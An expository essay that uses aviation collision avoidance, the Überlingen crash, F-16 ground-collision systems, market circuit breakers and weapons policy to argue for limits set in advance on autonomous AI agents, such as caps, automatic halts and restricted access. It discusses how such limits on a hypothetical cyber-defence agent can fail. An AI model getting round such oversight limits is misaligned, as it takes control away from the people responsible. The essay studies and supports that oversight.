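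Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and advising a climb carries a penalty of 100. If the chance of a collision is 2% without advice and 0.1% with a climb, the expected penalty is 200 for staying silent and 110 for advising the climb, so the system advises it. If the chance without advice is only 0.5%, the expected penalty for silence is 50, and the system stays silent. The human judgement lies in setting the penalties. Regulators, pilots and engineers can argue for years about how many needless alerts are worth one avoided collision, and the system then applies their answer in an instant.

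*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that a desktop computer could fill in a table of up to 10 million situations in about ten minutes. In flight, the system only has to look up the answer once a second, allowing for errors in its sensors.

People can inspect the table before anyone flies with it. When Kochenderfer and colleagues plotted part of a simplified version, engineers who had worked on TCAS for years were surprised to see a gap where the system gave no advice to two aircraft at almost the same height. The gap made sense, because a short wait would show which aircraft would pass above the other, and early advice might have to be reversed.

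### Testing the table

Encounters between aircraft suit advance testing because they follow stable physics and radar has recorded many of them. ACAS X's developers replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert, and generated others from statistical models of American air traffic. In these simulations, the 2012 version of ACAS X cut the risk of a near-collision to 4.8% of what it would be with no system, compared with 9.0% for TCAS. It also gave 40% fewer alerts than TCAS.

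But it gave 38% more alerts than TCAS when aircraft were approaching parallel runways, because the table, though calculated correctly, was based on a model that did not include such approaches. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) also criticises the model's assumption that the other aircraft moves at random, which is implausible because pilots fly towards a destination.

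Near-collisions are so rare that ordinary simulation would need billions of encounters to measure the risk. The developers therefore simulate dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and correct for this in the results. If they simulate one kind of encounter 1,000 times too often, they count each near-collision it produces as a thousandth of one. They also use a learning program to search for the most likely ways the system could fail.

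Real flights still revealed problems. Katz and colleagues report that test crews flew 279 scripted encounters, and that a later nine-month trial across the United States showed that the traffic warnings and the tracking of other aircraft needed to change. The system is now in service and broadcasts a message whenever it advises a manoeuvre. Analysts study these messages for signs of problems.

### Thirty-six seconds over Überlingen

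On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was working alone, handling both planes and a late arrival on another screen ten feet away. Maintenance work had disabled his visual collision warning and his telephone.

*Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, reports that the controller ordered the Tupolev to descend seven seconds after TCAS warned both crews of traffic. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the system was advising a climb, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the TCAS advice, killing all 71 people on board.

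If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. If both had ignored it, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would probably have passed about 1,100 feet below. They collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. Each crew was doing what its training required. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller above TCAS, and the German BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) concluded that the international rules and the manufacturer's instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory.

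Seventeen months earlier, two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in the same way. The rule is now clear. According to FOCA's *Resolution advisories* (2025), a notice from the Swiss aviation office, pilots must follow the system's advice immediately, even if it contradicts air traffic control. Controllers must stop directing an aircraft once its crew reports that it is responding to the advice.

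Patriot crews trusted a machine too much in the shootdowns, but pilots have better reasons to obey TCAS. TCAS coordinates its advice between the two aircraft, so a pilot who improvises may steer into the other one's escape route. A pilot is also unlikely to learn anything in 36 seconds that would justify overruling the system. The Patriot system was poor at telling friendly aircraft from missiles, and a commander had other sources to check. A company should demand obedience to a fast rule only where it has tested the rule widely and the person on the spot is unlikely to know better.

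Even then, it is hard to get pilots to obey. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined European radar recordings for EUROCONTROL and found that pilots often didn't fly the advised manoeuvre correctly. Some aircraft flew daily with TCAS out of service or set to give warnings only. These failures matter because, in earlier simulations, TCAS cut the risk of collision about 62-fold when both aircraft had it and responded, but only about eightfold when just one had it.

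The rule also had a gap. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting that the Tupolev was descending and reversing its advice to the Boeing from descend to climb. Its designers had assumed that pilots would comply, and they later changed the logic.

### A system that waits for the pilot

The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on its F-16s in 2014. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose and were never likely to accept a system that took over whenever the ground was close, so this one intervenes extremely late. Its designers had three aims, in order of priority: do no harm, don't get in the pilot's way, and prevent collisions with the ground.

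The system continuously predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain and takes control only when the escape path is about to touch a safety margin above the ground.

To find out how late the system should intervene, researchers had test pilots dive at the ground and pull up at the last moment they could tolerate. The pilots generally had about a second and a half to spare. If the system waits until less than that remains, almost any alert pilot will already have acted. It doesn't need to detect whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted, because the lack of a response is enough evidence. Test pilots also flew low through mountains to check that the system didn't interrupt normal flying.

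In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived at more than 600 knots. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled it upright and pulled it out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. Such claims are unusually convincing because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has few other ways to survive. But the system depends on an accurate map and position, and it doesn't prevent collisions with other aircraft.

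The defence agent can't wait like this, because an intruder may be faster than any analyst. But the company could use the idea to halt the agent automatically if it disconnects a third of a department and nobody responds within two minutes. The supervisor is presumably absent in that case, since anyone watching would have stepped in.

### Five seconds in Chicago

On 6 May 2010 an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, high-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The reselling raised the trading volume, so the program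 sold faster.

The price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. An automatic control at the Chicago exchange then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and the price steadied and began to recover. Individual shares kept falling, some to a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Economists still argue about how much the sale contributed to the crash. US prosecutors later charged a British trader who had been placing large orders he meant to cancel.

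The 9% setting was less cautious than it looked because it tied the program's speed to a quantity that its own sales could increase. The defence company would make the same mistake if it let the agent isolate computers in proportion to the number of alerts, because isolated computers can generate more alerts.

Since 2011 US brokers have had to check orders before they reach an exchange and block any that exceed set limits on price, size or capital. For most of the day, exchanges also stop most large companies' shares from trading more than 5% above or below their recent average price, and pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at either limit for 15 seconds. If the whole market falls 7% in a day, exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes, as they did four times in March 2020.

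A limit set in advance protects a firm only if it is enforced. On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital updated its trading software but missed one of eight servers. The old code on that server sent out millions of unintended orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The account where the shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

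### Missiles that won't wait

Military commanders face attacks in which waiting is as irreversible as acting. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot.

As revised in January 2023, the directive requires most new autonomous weapons to pass a review by senior officials before development and again before use. It exempts some weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, including those that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to approve each response. The exempt weapons may select only equipment as targets, not people, and must still pass testing and legal review.

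This is in effect an action envelope, with a permitted task, a restriction on targets and a person who can halt the system. But restricting targets to equipment would not have saved the crews that Patriot shot down in 2003, because the system had classified their aircraft as missiles. A limit on the type of target can be no more reliable than the machine's ability to recognise that type. Limits on place and time, such as firing only within a certain area while an attack is under way, depend less on that ability.

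### Where advance approval breaks down

Gardhouse and colleagues object that somebody must specify the trigger for an automatic shutdown in advance, which is often impossible for an agent that works in new situations. Even a mature system such as TCAS, the collision-avoidance system used on airliners, has gaps. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near the ground over Washington, killing 67 people. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS performed as intended. It gives no advice to climb or descend at such low altitudes, where a descent could be fatal.

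A partial answer is to limit amounts, which doesn't require predicting causes. The Chicago exchange's pause worked without anyone knowing why prices were falling, and a cap of ten isolations an hour limits the damage from a bug, an attack or something nobody has thought of. But a cap can't prevent a single disastrous action, so the envelope also has to list what the agent may do and exclude everything else.

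Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that undoing an action requires a safe state to return to. An organization can reconnect a computer, but it can't take back a document that its agent has sent to a competitor. It can forbid or delay actions that can't be undone. If delay would be just as harmful, as with an incoming missile, it may have to allow them, and these cases deserve the most testing.

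Limits also tend to grow. If a rival advertises an agent that isolates 100 computers an hour, the head of security may raise her own limit to 20, then 40, and each step will look small. Ghanem wants a named person to record every change. That makes the changes visible but doesn't remove the pressure to make them, and Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that an AI company can slow its own pace but not its rivals'. They also warn that a fixed rule doesn't eliminate discretion, because somebody still defines and measures the trigger. Market regulators reduced the competitive pressure by imposing the same order checks on every broker. The EU's AI Act does less, since according to Gardhouse and colleagues it requires the provider of a high-risk system to specify oversight measures but does not clearly require the company using the system to implement them.

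Two envelopes of pre-approved actions can each be safe alone but fail when combined. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 pauses on individual shares and funds, and traders struggled to price funds whose holdings had stopped trading. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide halts and abandoned them after four trading days because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before the next halt. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system used on aircraft, prevents conflicting manoeuvres by having one aircraft choose first and send the other a message such as "do not climb". Cyber-defence agents at two companies that share data have no equivalent, so each might cut off the other's computers and treat the broken connection as further evidence of an attack.

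### An agent that can do almost anything

These examples all involve narrow tasks. ACAS X uses five quantities to choose from a short list of manoeuvres, whereas a general-purpose office agent can read any text and type any command. Even with only 100 commands, a ten-step task allows 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, different sequences, and a sequence may be harmful even if each step is fine on its own. For example, opening the salary file and then sending an email could be a leak.

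Mathematical proof can cover more cases than testing, but only if people can state precisely what they want to prove. Researchers have compressed the ACAS X table into neural networks, and software can check whether such a network always advises a climb when the other aircraft is below and both are flying level. Engineers can express "below" in numbers, but nobody knows how to do that for "this email gives a misleading impression".

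The most practical approach is to restrict what the agent can reach. Ghanem, for example, would let a model generate and run attacks at its own speed only against an isolated copy of a system, with outgoing connections blocked. An office agent could work on copies of files, spend up to $50 and draft emails for a person to send. These restrictions limit the damage but also make the agent less useful, and the person who sends the emails may stop reading them. Ghanem suggests dividing the job into separate actions and deciding how much freedom the agent should have in each. That works for payments and deletions but badly for advice, where the same action can be harmless or disastrous depending on the words.

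### Imagining that it has already failed

Gary Klein devised the *premortem*, a simple way to look for gaps in a plan. The leader tells the team to imagine that the plan has gone ahead and failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down why, and the leader collects one reason at a time from each person. People who would hesitate to criticise the plan can raise doubts more easily, because the exercise takes the failure for granted.

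Suppose the defence company tries this on its envelope. A network engineer writes that the reconnect command travels over the network the agent has just cut. A payroll clerk writes that salaries go out from an ordinary office computer on the last Friday of the month. Someone else writes that the head of security was on holiday when the envelope lapsed, so the agent switched itself off. The company can fix all three problems in advance by giving the command a separate connection, requiring approval to isolate the payroll computer, and naming a deputy.

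The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. Klein's 2007 article in Harvard Business Review reported that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to identify the reasons for it by 30%. The underlying research, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), found that people gave more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as certain, but didn't establish that the reasons were correct. In a later experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), 178 people evaluated a plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but the experiment didn't test whether premortems lead to plans that fail less often.

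A premortem takes about half an hour, so it is probably worth doing even on this evidence. The defence company could also test it by having one team review the envelope with a premortem and another without, then running both revised versions through the same simulated attacks and faults.
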